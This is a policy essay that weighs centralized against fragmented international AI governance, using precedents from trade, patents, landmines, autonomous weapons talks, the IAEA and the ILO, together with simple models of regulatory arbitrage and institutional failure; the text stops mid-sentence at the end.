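Cihon and colleagues find good arguments for both centralized and fragmented governance when it comes to coordination. A central body gives states a focal point and reduces the number of conflicting mandates. But separate institutions sometimes adjust to one another without a central body directing them. Several international organizations have worked to cut greenhouse gas emissions in their own fields, often at the request of the parties to the UN climate convention. In trade, they write, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and many regional, bilateral and sectoral treaties "all coalesced together into the WTO". This took decades, with long periods of inaction.

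Governments had planned a central trade organization from the beginning, so the trade example is less spontaneous than it sounds. They signed the GATT in 1947 as an interim agreement and intended an International Trade Organization (ITO) to absorb it. According to the Levy Institute, a US center for economic research, the ITO was never created, largely because of political division within the United States. The trade system then had to rely on the provisional agreement alone.

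The GATT survived partly because its members applied its rules flexibly. *Road from GATT to MTO* (Patterson and Patterson, 1994) describes an "evolution through tolerance", in which members put up with measures that broke the agreement's strict terms. One clause let countries keep certain older laws, and the United States used it to keep reserving coastal shipping for American vessels. When the WTO opened in 1995, it took over common rules that governments had been extending for almost 50 years, but many regional and bilateral trade deals remained separate.

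Both examples of self-organization had a core institution from early on. Trade had the GATT, and climate policy had a UN convention whose members could ask other organizations for help. AI had no equivalent in 2020, since the OECD principles were recent and non-binding. These two cases therefore do not show that separate AI bodies would coordinate without a core institution, though they might.

The case for polycentric governance rests on experiment and learning, so it does not depend on convergence. Cihon and colleagues compare this case to faith in a free market, but doubt that the market for AI institutions is competitive. A great power can act like a dominant buyer that institutions have to suit. Computing power and machine learning expertise are also highly concentrated. Rules on computing power or data would affect almost every use of AI, so separate bodies for health, transport and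 weapons could not easily set them alone.

### Two recommendations and a way to keep watch

Both papers conclude that the design of a central body matters more than the choice to have one. A flexible and powerful institution with a manageable set of issues could be worth having, but a poor one that states could not easily replace might be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because it would block something better. Both papers also recommend monitoring the existing institutions, since fragmentation was likely to persist for some time.

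For this purpose, Cihon and colleagues suggest following three things over time.

| Theme | Question | What an observer might look for |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Do the principles and rules of different bodies contradict each other? | Two sets of rules that a country cannot follow at once |
| Coordination | Are the bodies taking steps to complement each other? | Liaison arrangements, joint projects, rules that reinforce one another |
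| Catalyst | Do the bodies organize themselves to fill gaps? | New work on uncovered problems, such as AI-enabled cyberwarfare |

Researchers would survey officials and experts, map which bodies cite one another, and use software to look for contradictions in meeting minutes and official statements. The OECD's AI Policy Observatory or the board made up of the heads of UN bodies would regularly review the results, which would inform a democratic decision on whether to centralize further.

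The scheme does not specify how much conflict, or how many gaps, would justify a central body, so supporters and opponents of centralization could each find support in the same results. Both suggested reviewers also belong to the system under review. The measure of conflict may mislead too. In the dispute over plant genes, developing countries deliberately created inconsistent rules to reopen the subject, and a survey would count this bargaining tactic as a failure.

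Waiting for the results of monitoring could be risky. Cihon and colleagues argue that early decisions constrain later ones, so by the time monitoring shows that separate institutions are inadequate, states may already be committed to them. But states that build a central body at once risk locking in a bad design. The recommendation to monitor makes most sense if a bad central body would be harder to undo than a collection of inadequate small ones. Cihon and colleagues seem to believe this, but their examples do not establish it.

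The forecast of continued fragmentation has held up. Klein and Patrick (2024) still expected a regime complex instead of a "single, tidy, institutional solution", and CFR's *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* describes 2025 as the year when hopes for coherence across borders gave way to fragmented regulation. The forecast was fairly safe, since Cihon and colleagues think some fragmentation is unavoidable without a world government. Pankakoski and Vihma (2017), in *Fragmentation in International Law and Global Governance*, warn that the word "fragmentation" can make the process look inevitable. The persistence of fragmentation is also weak evidence of whether it works, which the monitoring was meant to assess.

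Maas later wrote a book on the subject, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*. According to LawAI's description of the book, many approaches will be "too static" unless they adapt to changes in AI, in international law and in the politics of the regime complex. On this view, how institutions change after their founding matters more than the initial choice between one body and many.

### Objections to arguing from precedent

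Cihon and colleagues do not explain how they chose their precedents. They illustrate each consideration with a few examples, mostly from trade and the environment. A systematic comparison would also need counterexamples, such as central bodies that had little power and fragmented systems that worked well. The International Trade Organization (ITO), which states refused to create, is an obvious omission. Anyone who looks only at the central institutions that exist will overestimate the power that centralization brings, because that sample leaves out proposals that failed.

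The conference paper cites the Montreal Protocol as evidence that fragmentation does harm, because of HFCs, and later as an example of successful cooperation that gained members and strengthened its rules. Both descriptions are fair, because whether governance counts as fragmented depends on how broadly the observer defines the field, as Biermann and colleagues had noted. Similarly, a strong treaty on autonomous weapons alone could count as a central regime or as one more fragment of AI governance.

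A precedent makes a better argument when it comes with conditions, because a critic can check whether they apply. In discussing slowness, Cihon and colleagues cite earlier research that found regimes for new technologies are hard to build when a few states have much larger stakes than the rest, or when companies know far more than governments. They point out that both conditions hold for AI. The WTO example comes with no such conditions. Trade differs from AI in what members gain by joining, how easily they can punish each other and how much the subject involves national security, and any of these differences could account for the WTO's strength.

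The support of powerful states is another possible explanation. Steinberg (2002), in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, studied decision-making at the GATT and the WTO, where consensus rules formally gave every member an equal say. Steinberg calls this system "organized hypocrisy". He found that members launched rounds of trade talks by bargaining within the rules, but powerful states used leverage from outside the rules to close them, and the closing stage produced the binding law. The European Community and the United States dominated the agenda.

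The ITO's failure fits this account. It would have been a central trade organization, but it lacked domestic support in the United States, whereas the WTO had American backing and succeeded. Both were centralized, so centralization cannot explain the different outcomes, although the two organizations were almost half a century apart and differed in many other ways. Steinberg's evidence concerns who shaped the rules, and it does not show that structure is irrelevant. Powerful states kept the consensus system because it gave them useful information about what other states would accept. Once the rules existed, they influenced environmental negotiations that trade ministries did not run.

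Cihon and colleagues concede much of this. They note that the WTO, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank all had explicit American support and "may have simply manifested state power in institutional form". They write that the problem in AI may be geopolitical rather than structural. States with a technological lead have broadly opposed a ban on autonomous weapons and a convention on cyberwarfare. Moving those disputes into a new organization would not change what these states want. It could make matters worse by using up scarce political attention and taking the subject away from bodies with experience in it.

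If they are right, the case for centralization becomes much narrower. A central body would still save small countries money and reduce duplicated work, but it would not have the political power that the WTO example suggested. Structure might still matter, because an institution can change what states find worthwhile. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, for example, changed the incentives of countries that had not joined. But those restrictions worked because the members already included the main markets. A comparable AI agreement would need the leading AI powers among its founders, and Cihon and colleagues thought those states were the most likely to refuse.

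## Forum shopping and regulatory arbitrage in patents, weapons and AI

Critics of fragmented governance worry that states and companies will avoid strict rules. States do this by forum shopping among international bodies. Companies do it through regulatory arbitrage, moving an activity to the country whose rules cost the least to follow.

Forum shopping affects which international rules are made, while regulatory arbitrage exploits differences in national laws or in how strictly countries enforce them. A single global body for AI might leave states with no other forum for their demands, but companies could still move to member countries that applied its rules less strictly.

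### How states change venues

Cihon and colleagues distinguish four forms of forum shopping.

| Form | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | A state takes an issue from one organization to another | Rich countries took patents from a UN agency to the trade talks |
| Abandoning | A state leaves an organization, often hoping that the loss of its money will change the organization's policies | The United States left UNESCO in 1984 |
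| Creating | States found a new forum with different members or rules | Supporters of a landmine ban negotiated their own treaty |
| Playing venues against each other | A state pursues the same goal in two organizations, which then compete for its approval | Two organizations have handled intellectual property since the WTO opened |

A government may move an issue to another forum to gain more influence over it. It may also do so to placate voters, by choosing a forum with little power to act.

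Forum shopping can happen without a deliberate national strategy. *Forum Shopping in the Global Intellectual Property Rights Regime* (De Bièvre and Thomann, 2010) includes the specialization of government agencies among the causes. Health officials go to the World Health Organization and trade officials to the WTO, and each group may prefer the body it knows. The split between environment and trade ministries over plant genes was partly of this kind.

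### Intellectual property

In the 1970s and early 1980s, developing countries wanted looser international patent rules. Many of them restricted what companies could patent, and they wanted more freedom to issue compulsory licenses, which let a manufacturer produce a patented drug without the owner's consent. When the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) tried to take up the subject, rich countries resisted and steered it toward the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency that administers the main patent treaty, the Paris Convention.

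The talks at WIPO went badly for both sides. According to *The rise and rule of a trade-based strategy* (Sell, 2010), rich countries came reluctantly and only to prevent a weaker patent system, but during the negotiations they began to demand a stronger one. The attempt to revise the Paris Convention had failed by 1985. Rich countries then took their demands to the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which began in 1986 and ended in 1994 with the WTO's TRIPS agreement.

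Patents were an odd subject for trade talks, because trade agreements usually remove barriers to competition, while a patent gives its owner a temporary monopoly. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati, a prominent defender of free trade, complained that the WTO had become a "royalty collection agency". But the trade talks offered patent owners an advantage, because a country that broke the rules could face trade retaliation.

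American pressure also helped tie intellectual property to trade. Under the US Trade Act of 1988, a country that resisted the United States in multilateral talks on intellectual property risked an investigation that could lead to trade sanctions. GRAIN, an organization that supports small farmers, calls this an open threat. It says developing countries kept negotiating because rich countries' negotiators and the GATT secretariat told them that a multilateral agreement might at least limit such unilateral action.

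Sell thinks market size alone doesn't explain why the United States got the venue it wanted, because the country had a huge market throughout and had repeatedly failed. Makers of luxury goods had tried and failed to get an agreement against counterfeiting in the previous trade round, which ended in 1979. In 1986 the US Trade Representative, Clayton Yeutter, complained that companies in Canada, Europe and Japan were not pressing their governments to include intellectual property in the new round. Even American copyright owners preferred bilateral deals, because they feared that negotiators would trade away their interests.

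Sell attributes the change largely to American institutions. Congress gave trade officials more authority over intellectual property, and advisory committees gave companies regular access to those officials. The companies lobbied for a larger trade office, which then promoted their demands. They also spent years persuading other businesses. Market size made American threats credible, but on Sell's account the treaty also required domestic organization.

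TRIPS was costly for the countries that had started the dispute. By 2005 all but the least developed had to bring their laws into line with it, and large payments went to companies in rich countries.

Developing countries and campaigners responded by changing venues themselves, a strategy that Helfer (2009) calls regime shifting in *Regime Shifting in the International Intellectual Property System*. They raised their objections in bodies dealing with biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights, whose officials and mandates were closer to their interests. Some of these efforts led to treaty negotiations, including those on the FAO seed treaty. Others produced non-binding declarations or new interpretations of existing rules. In 2001 WTO members declared that TRIPS should not prevent governments from protecting public health.

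Weaker states can use forum shopping too, though usually with less success. Cihon and colleagues note that the United States led most of the successful cases. In the patent dispute, rich countries obtained TRIPS, a binding agreement backed by sanctions. Developing countries obtained exceptions, interpretations and a treaty on one part of the subject, but TRIPS remained in force.

The case also complicates the argument that centralization prevents forum shopping. Rich countries chose the trade system because it was becoming strong and centralized. Governments could likewise try to bring data, copyright or labor disputes into a central AI body if it had the best means of enforcement. They could also still move AI issues from that body to the trade system, unless they closed off other forums.

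### Landmines

The landmine ban is a more encouraging precedent for those who want to leave a stalled forum. Landmines fell under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with protocols for different types of weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision. They agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995 but could not agree to ban antipersonnel mines.

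Canada then invited governments that wanted a ban to negotiate one outside the UN process. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the resulting Ottawa Treaty. Opponents cannot veto decisions made in a forum that admits only supporters, but they are not bound by those decisions either, and the United States, Russia and China stayed out of the treaty.

WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) points out that the United States gradually stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpile, even though it hadn't joined the treaty banning them. The treaty may have influenced that decision by making landmines less acceptable, although the United States could also have had military reasons. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland began to withdraw from the treaty, citing the threat from Russia. The ban was easier to conclude in the 1990s without the major military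 powers, but it left members exposed when Russia, which is outside the treaty, became more dangerous.

### Autonomous weapons

Diplomats have discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention, under the same convention since 2014. At a meeting that ended in September 2018, most of the 88 participating states wanted to begin negotiating a treaty the following year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Majority call for a new ban treaty* (2018). Human Rights Watch coordinated the campaign for a ban, so it had an interest in showing broad support. Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed a treaty or any other new measure. France and Germany suggested a political declaration instead. Because decisions required consensus, the states agreed only on non-binding principles and more discussion.

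Campaigners soon threatened to take the issue elsewhere. Cihon and colleagues thought moving it might spur progress, but could also encourage more forum shopping or produce a weak agreement that nobody implemented.

The convention's review conference in December 2021 gave the campaigners another reason to leave when it again failed to start negotiations. A campaign representative told the delegates that the discussion would have to move, probably on the Ottawa model, with a core group of countries gradually persuading others to join. EVZ's *„Roboții ucigași” sunt la orizont*, a Romanian news report, also includes the opposing view from the final declaration, which called the convention the appropriate forum because it tries to balance humanitarian concerns against military needs. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, saw conditions similar to those that had preceded the treaties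 on landmines and cluster munitions.

Supporters of a treaty stayed in the convention anyway. In 2023 the convention's members told a group of experts to work until the next review conference in 2026 and to adopt its report by consensus. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had just asked for a finished treaty by 2026, as Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* points out.

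In November 2024 the CCW's members could hold their annual meeting only informally, because Russia would not confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting limited what observers could do. Varella (2024) writes in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that Russian delegates had also tried to obstruct civil society groups at earlier disarmament meetings.

Supporters of a treaty then opened a second venue without leaving the first. A General Assembly resolution in late 2024 set up informal talks in New York, which countries outside the convention could also join. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed a forum where no single state could block discussion. The talks also covered ethics and human rights, which the coalition thought the convention was neglecting. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in the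 Assembly's disarmament committee (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The Assembly decides by majority, but its resolutions cannot impose a weapons ban on states.

The convention's expert group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, so the convention was not completely deadlocked by then. The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch treaty negotiations, while the United States proposed a five-year timetable for drafting non-binding guidelines. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure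 forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Governments agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years but did not decide whether it would be binding. The expert group will develop the text and recommend a legal form, which could be a binding protocol to the convention, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity to begin treaty negotiations. Any agreement will again need the consent of all 128 parties, which is expected to push it toward the weakest terms they can all accept, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

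Some observers and former military officials say that states should now be ready to consider another process. But ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports that, before the conference, the UN and the ICRC jointly called the convention the "clearest path available" to binding rules. After at least seven years of threats to leave, supporters of a treaty were still negotiating under the convention.

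One reason may be that the threat does little harm to opponents such as Russia and the United States, which could refuse to join an outside treaty and continue developing autonomous weapons. Such a treaty would influence them only if it made the weapons disreputable, or if they cared about keeping allies inside a common agreement. The landmine ban seems to have had some effect of this kind. But governments may find it harder to give up a new technology they are investing heavily in than an old weapon they can replace by other means. The second venue in New York might have increased pressure on the convention, but the modest result in Geneva makes it hard to tell.

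Cihon and colleagues suggest that a well-designed central body could deter forum shopping. The weapons case shows that this would depend heavily on its voting rule. A frustrated majority has reason to take the issue to another forum if every member has a veto, while powerful states that expect to be outvoted have reason to leave or never join if the majority can bind everyone. An AI organization could give powerful states extra votes or let them opt out of some rules, but then its decisions would constrain them less.

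### From the International Panel to the Global Partnership on AI

Forum shopping has occurred in AI governance too. Canada and France proposed a panel on AI in 2018, but the United States blocked it in the G7 because the Trump administration feared that steps toward regulation would slow innovation, so the talks moved to the OECD.

The United States later changed its position on the Global Partnership on AI, having come to see it as a way to limit China's influence on international AI governance. The partnership opened in June 2020 with 15 founding members, and Brazil, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain joined before the end of the year. It was meant to bring together experts from governments, industry, universities and civil society to work on particular AI issues. The OECD hosted its secretariat, and the partnership adopted the OECD's AI principles. In 2024 the OECD and the partnership's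 members combined it with the OECD's own work on AI.

Changing venues helped break a deadlock and, in about two years, led to an institution that the United States would join. The institution did not include China or Russia, although both belonged to the G20, which in 2019 had endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. Principles from a small forum had thus gained support beyond its own members. China has since promoted a rival venue, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

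This history doesn't fit either side's usual account of forum shopping very well. The partnership could have become another competing body, but it ended up inside an existing one, which reduced the duplication. The history also cannot show whether American resistance made the institution much weaker. The original panel would not have had regulatory powers either, so the United States did not force the panel's supporters to give up binding rules.

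Companies also preferred some venues to others. Cihon and colleagues observed that the OECD's group of AI experts included representatives of leading companies, while those companies did not seem to give the same priority to UN meetings such as the Internet Governance Forum. A company can choose between forums in this way without relocating to another jurisdiction. But its choice can give one forum more technical expertise than another, and governments may then prefer that forum for advice on AI. A central body that depended on company experts would have to persuade them to attend.

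### Companies choosing jurisdictions

Regulatory arbitrage depends on what a company saves by leaving and what it loses. Suppose a country introduces a costly rule for AI developers, and a company can avoid it by moving abroad. It leaves if

C > R + m × V

where C is the cost of complying, R is the cost of relocating, V is the profit the company makes in all its markets, and m is the share of that profit it loses by leaving. All amounts cover the same period.

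As an illustration with invented numbers, let C be 40, R be 15 and V be 500, in millions of dollars.

| Share of profit lost (m) | Cost of leaving | Cost of complying | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 40 | Leave |
| 3% | 30 | 40 | Leave |
| 5% | 40 | 40 | Either |
| 10% | 65 | 40 | Stay |

The company leaves if it can keep all its customers, but stays if leaving would cost it more than 5 percent of its profit. The break-even share is (C − R) / V. If compliance cost 80 instead of 40, the company would stay only if it stood to lose more than 13 percent. A country can therefore impose stricter rules without driving companies away if access to its market is worth more to them.

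The incentive to relocate depends largely on what the law covers. If it applies only to companies developing AI within the country, a developer can move abroad and still sell in the country, so m may be close to zero. If it applies to every AI product sold in the country, moving does not help, and the company has to comply or withhold the product. Withholding involves no relocation cost, so in the example it pays whenever the country accounts for less than 8 percent of the company's profit (40 divided by 500). A small country that regulates sales may therefore lose access to some products.

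Large markets can also spread their rules abroad, because a company that has changed its product for one of them may sell the same version everywhere to avoid the expense of maintaining two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect when the rules come from the European Union. It can produce common rules without a central institution or a treaty, but it works best when a product is hard to divide by country. A company may use a training method that complies with one market's rules for all its customers, but if a rule affects a feature that the company can switch off for European users, users elsewhere may see no change.

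Sell's account of the patent dispute suggests that a large market gives a country only limited influence over other countries' laws. The United States needed decades and a reorganization of its trade policy to get other governments to adopt its patent rules. Getting a company to change its product is easier, however, because the company can decide for itself that compliance is profitable.

AI and technology companies have used or discussed these options. Meta's terms for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, did not grant rights to people and companies based in the European Union. In September 2025, Apple launched live translation for its AirPods earphones but withheld it from EU users for a few months, citing EU competition law. Also that September, news outlets reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California because of opposition to the company's restructuring. OpenAI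 said it had no plans to leave.

These examples mostly involve withholding products rather than moving laboratories, and they do not show how common either is. A company can also blame regulation for a delay that has technical or commercial causes. Relocation may be especially expensive for AI companies, because they need researchers, data centers and investors as well as an office. But a company could keep its headquarters where it is and move only the regulated activity, such as training a model, which would make R much smaller.

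Governments find it hard to judge a company's threat to leave because the company knows its own costs better than they do. In the example, a company that would lose 10 percent of its profit by leaving should stay, since leaving would cost it 65 and complying 40. If it persuaded the government that complying would cost 80, its threat would look credible, and the government might weaken a rule that would not have driven anyone away. The lack of relocations would not show that arbitrage had no effect, because the threat alone had changed the law.

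Governments can reduce this pressure by acting together. Suppose two countries each account for 4 percent of the company's profit and can close their markets to companies that relocate to avoid the rule. If only one country adopts the rule, the company would lose 35 by leaving and 40 by complying, so it leaves. If both adopt the rule and close their markets to companies that leave, it would lose 55 by leaving, so it stays. The countries need an agreement and a way to enforce it, but not necessarily a global organization. Later proposals would extend this idea by certifying jurisdictions that meet common standards and restricting trade with those that do not. These restrictions would be hard to enforce if developers in an uncertified country released their models for anyone to download.

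## Slow and brittle institutions in trade, climate, labor and nuclear energy

Cihon and colleagues count slowness and brittleness as one argument against a central body, but the argument combines three objections. States may take too long to found the body. Once it exists, it may be too slow to change. And if it fails or an industry captures it, the damage may be worse than if the same happened to one of many small bodies. An institution can be slow to found but quick to change, or the reverse, so each objection needs its own evidence.

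### How long founding takes

The most quoted figures come from tariff talks. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to cut tariffs by an average of 26 percent. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38 percent.

Later trade rounds all look slow compared with the 1947 round, which was unusually productive. VoxEU's *Why do trade negotiations take so long* lists all eight rounds. In 1949, 20 members talked for 8 months and cut tariffs by only 3 percent, while in the 1960s 74 members took 42 months and cut them by 37 percent. The Uruguay Round cut tariffs by 5 percent per year of talks, slightly more than the 1949 round, which had about a sixth as many members. The comparison is rough because the figures for the first five rounds cover only American tariffs.

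The Uruguay Round's agenda also went far beyond tariffs, covering nearly every open trade question, including farming, services and intellectual property. Ministers gave themselves four years but missed their 1990 deadline because they could not agree on farming. According to the WTO's *Uruguay Round*, the delay "had some merits" because it gave negotiators time to make progress on services, intellectual property and the creation of the WTO.

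Smaller trade deals offer better evidence that negotiations slow down as more countries join. The economists Christoph Moser and Andrew Rose studied 88 regional agreements from 1988 to 2009. The talks took 28 months on average, and significantly longer when more countries took part, especially countries from different regions.

Most of the global tariff bargaining took place inside an existing trade regime, so it is better evidence of how slowly a large membership changes its rules than of how long it takes to found a new institution. New treaties and organizations have taken from six months to almost ten years.

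| Agreement | Starting point | Text adopted or signed | In force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on early notification of nuclear accidents | Chernobyl accident, April 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | 6 months |
| Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | American proposal, December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 3 years 8 months |
| Montreal Protocol | Vienna Convention, March 1985 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 3 years 9 months |
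| WTO agreement | Start of the Uruguay Round, September 1986 | April 1994 | January 1995 | 8 years 3 months |
| Kyoto Protocol | Mandate to negotiate, April 1995 | December 1997 | February 2005 | 9 years 10 months |

Cihon and colleagues use the Kyoto Protocol as an example of slowness, saying it took three years to negotiate and another eight to take effect, though the second stage lasted just over seven. It took that long because at least 55 countries had to ratify the protocol first, including industrialized countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused, the others could not reach the emissions threshold without Russia, which ratified in late 2004.

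The Montreal Protocol similarly could not take effect until 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the restricted chemicals had ratified it. Such a threshold lets one large holdout delay a treaty, but it caused little delay here because the largest consumers wanted the treaty.

### The quick founding of the IAEA

The IAEA promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it in a speech to the United Nations during the Cold War. Eight countries wrote a first draft, and the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks in July 1955. A group of twelve then settled the text in about eight weeks in early 1956, according to *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* by Fischer, who took part in the negotiations and later became a senior official of the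 agency. That autumn, 82 states attended a conference of just over a month, and all of them supported the result. *Atoms for Peace*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, called this "truly remarkable". The agency was established once 26 countries had ratified the text, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA celebrates 60th anniversary* (2017).

One reason is that a small group drafted the statute and the large conference changed little. The drafters also favored the leading nuclear states. The statute gives most of the power to a Board of Governors, and the five countries most advanced in nuclear technology were assured a seat there for as long as they kept their lead. Leading countries in other regions, such as India and Brazil, got a similar promise.

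The statute also required little of members, who could expect nuclear material, equipment and training in return. They accepted inspections, called safeguards, only on what the agency supplied or what they asked it to inspect. Even so, developing countries feared that safeguards would divide the world into nuclear "haves" and "have-nots", as the University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History* notes, and India worked to weaken them.

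The nuclear case weakens an argument by Cihon and colleagues, who expect slow progress on a new technology when a few states have much larger stakes in it than the rest. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies and were far ahead of almost everyone in nuclear technology. They still founded an agency in less than four years, although its inspections were weak and it gave the leading countries permanent privileges.

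The agency also opened long before it could do its main job. *Looking back*, Fischer's short retrospective for the agency's thirtieth anniversary, lists the four tasks Eisenhower had in mind: drawing down the superpowers' stocks of bomb material, distributing that material for peaceful use, making sure nobody turned it back into weapons, and spreading nuclear knowledge. By 1957 the agency could not expect to do any of these soon. The superpowers were not going to hand over their stocks. There was a glut of nuclear material, which everyone had expected to be scarce. The agency had no safeguards, and a UN conference in 1955 had already made most of the nuclear secrets public.

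IAEA inspectors made their first visit in 1962, to a research reactor in Norway, more than eight years after Eisenhower's speech. In the meantime, the United States attached its own safeguards to its exports, and Euratom, the nuclear organization of six Western European countries, drew up a system while the much larger IAEA was still arguing about one. In the 1960s the IAEA took over responsibilities from supplier countries, so these temporary, separate arrangements did not prevent later centralization.

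A comparable delay could matter more for AI. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *When AI builds itself* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, says this length doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double 11 times in the 44 months that separated Eisenhower's speech from the founding of the IAEA. If AI systems could do one-hour tasks when an AI agency was proposed, they could do tasks of about 2,000 hours, a full working year, by the time it opened. This calculation illustrates the scale of the delay but is not a forecast, since METR considers its measurements unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours and the trend may not last.

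States can set up international bodies faster without a treaty. They formed the network of AI safety institutes without one, about a year after the first institutes began, and the UN's scientific panel on AI needed only a General Assembly resolution. But such bodies cannot bind anyone. States may therefore have to choose between accepting a weak AI body soon and waiting for a strong one, unless the leading states agree early on what they want.

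### Reform at the International Labour Organization

Cihon and colleagues cite the International Labour Organization (ILO), which had trouble reforming itself in the 1990s, as an example of brittleness. The ILO writes treaties on working conditions. Governments hold half the seats in its governing bodies, and unions and employers' associations hold a quarter each.

The treaties had few takers. Between 1960 and 2009, a new one had fewer than 13 ratifications on average five years after its adoption, as Baccaro and Mele (2012), in *Pathology of Path Dependency?*, found in the organization's own records. Two successive directors-general concluded that the ILO had to change. They tried three reforms:

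- *A social label.* In 1997 Michel Hansenne proposed that a government could label all goods made on its territory as meeting basic labor standards, provided it accepted inspections. Developing countries saw this as protectionism in disguise, and employers said the ILO had no mandate for such schemes. The idea had disappeared from the agenda by 1999, apart from a later project in Cambodia's clothing industry that the United States paid for.
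- *A role for other groups.* Hansenne's successor, Juan Somavia, wanted closer ties with charities, campaign groups and associations of informal workers. In 2002 unions and employers secured a resolution that the ILO must consult them on which of these groups it works with. By then the two sides rarely agreed on policy, but they agreed on this.
- *General principles in place of detailed treaties.* This reform succeeded. In 1998 the ILO adopted a declaration that commits every member to a few basic principles, such as freedom of association and an end to forced labor, whether or not the member has ratified the treaties on them.

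Critics think the declaration replaced precise duties with vague ones. But "failed reform" describes only part of the ILO's record. A 1999 treaty against the worst forms of child labor gained 150 ratifications in five years, by far the best result in the organization's history. *The ILO's role in global governance* (Jakovleski, Jerbi and Biersteker, 2019) credits the ILO with "a remarkable ability to adapt". The ILO has also outlived the League of Nations, with which it was founded in 1919.

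Baccaro and Mele blame the ILO's failures on the seats that unions and employers have held since its founding, which in practice let either group block what it dislikes. A small organization with the same rule would have the same problem, so this is a fault of the voting system more than of centralization. It still matters for AI, because Kemp and colleagues followed the ILO's model in proposing to give non-state groups a vote in a UN regime for AI. Whichever companies and associations got those votes at the start would have reason to keep newcomers out, even if the industry changed considerably.

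The IAEA has adapted more easily, mostly without amending its founding text, which states have done only three times. The Board can approve new safeguards on its own authority, and introduced two comprehensive systems between 1964 and 1971. After the Chernobyl accident, governments used the agency to negotiate the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), which requires states to warn other countries of nuclear accidents. They adopted it five months after the explosion, and it took effect a month later because it required the consent of only three states. An existing central body can be much faster than states that must first create one.

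These changes usually followed a disaster or a scandal. In Fischer's account, countries with advanced nuclear industries kept the agency at a distance while all went well and gave it more to do when something went wrong. The 1991 discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program, for instance, led them to strengthen safeguards. An AI agency that improved only after failures would be acceptable for risks where the first failure is survivable, but it would be a poor defense against the catastrophic risks that most worry some supporters of centralization.

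### Capture of one forum or of many

Cihon and colleagues argue that a central body is easier to capture because lobbyists have only one place to go. They cite the World Health Organization (WHO) during the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. Critics accused it of giving in to corporate influence, since declaring a pandemic triggered large vaccine orders and some of its advisers had ties to manufacturers.

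The evidence for this accusation is thin. An independent committee that reviewed the WHO's response reported in 2011 that it had found no sign of commercial influence on the decisions, though it criticized how the WHO handled conflicts of interest. The WHO had also kept the names of its emergency advisers secret during the pandemic, so outsiders could not check for themselves. The episode shows how suspicion can damage a central body that many countries rely on, even when there is little evidence that companies captured it.

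Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that having many forums also favors whoever can afford to attend them all. If being effective in one forum costs a million dollars a year, five forums cost five million, which a large AI company can easily pay and most campaign groups cannot. Splitting governance into many bodies therefore makes resisting capture more expensive as well as capture itself, and the effect on resistance may well be larger.

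Having many forums makes it harder for the company to get a lenient rule applied everywhere, because it has to win in every body that could write a strict one. But if the company needs only one lenient place to operate, many forums help it, since it has to win over only the weakest body.

### Do all the parts have to fail?

Cihon and colleagues argue that when a central body fails, the failure is more likely to be severe because the body handles many issues. They write that a regime complex would fail in the same way only if all of its institutions broke, or failed to innovate, at once.

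Some invented numbers help to test this. Suppose five bodies govern AI, and each has a 30 percent chance of failing over some period. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.002, or 0.2 percent.

A single central body with the same 30 percent chance would be more than a hundred times as likely to leave the world with no working institution. On these assumptions, the case for many bodies is very strong.

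But independence is a strong assumption. The five bodies might depend on money from the same government, information from the same companies or advice from the same few experts. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of an event that breaks all five together, such as a collapse in relations between the leading AI powers. To keep each body's overall chance of failure at 30 percent, its chance of failing when no such event occurs has to be 12.5 percent, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. The chance that all five fail is then

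0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125⁵ ≈ 0.20, or 20 percent.

Each body is as reliable as before, but total failure has become about 80 times more likely, because nearly all of the protection depended on the assumption that the bodies fail independently.

For some dangers the world doesn't have to lose all five bodies. If one lax body is enough to cause the harm, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one fails. With independent failures this is

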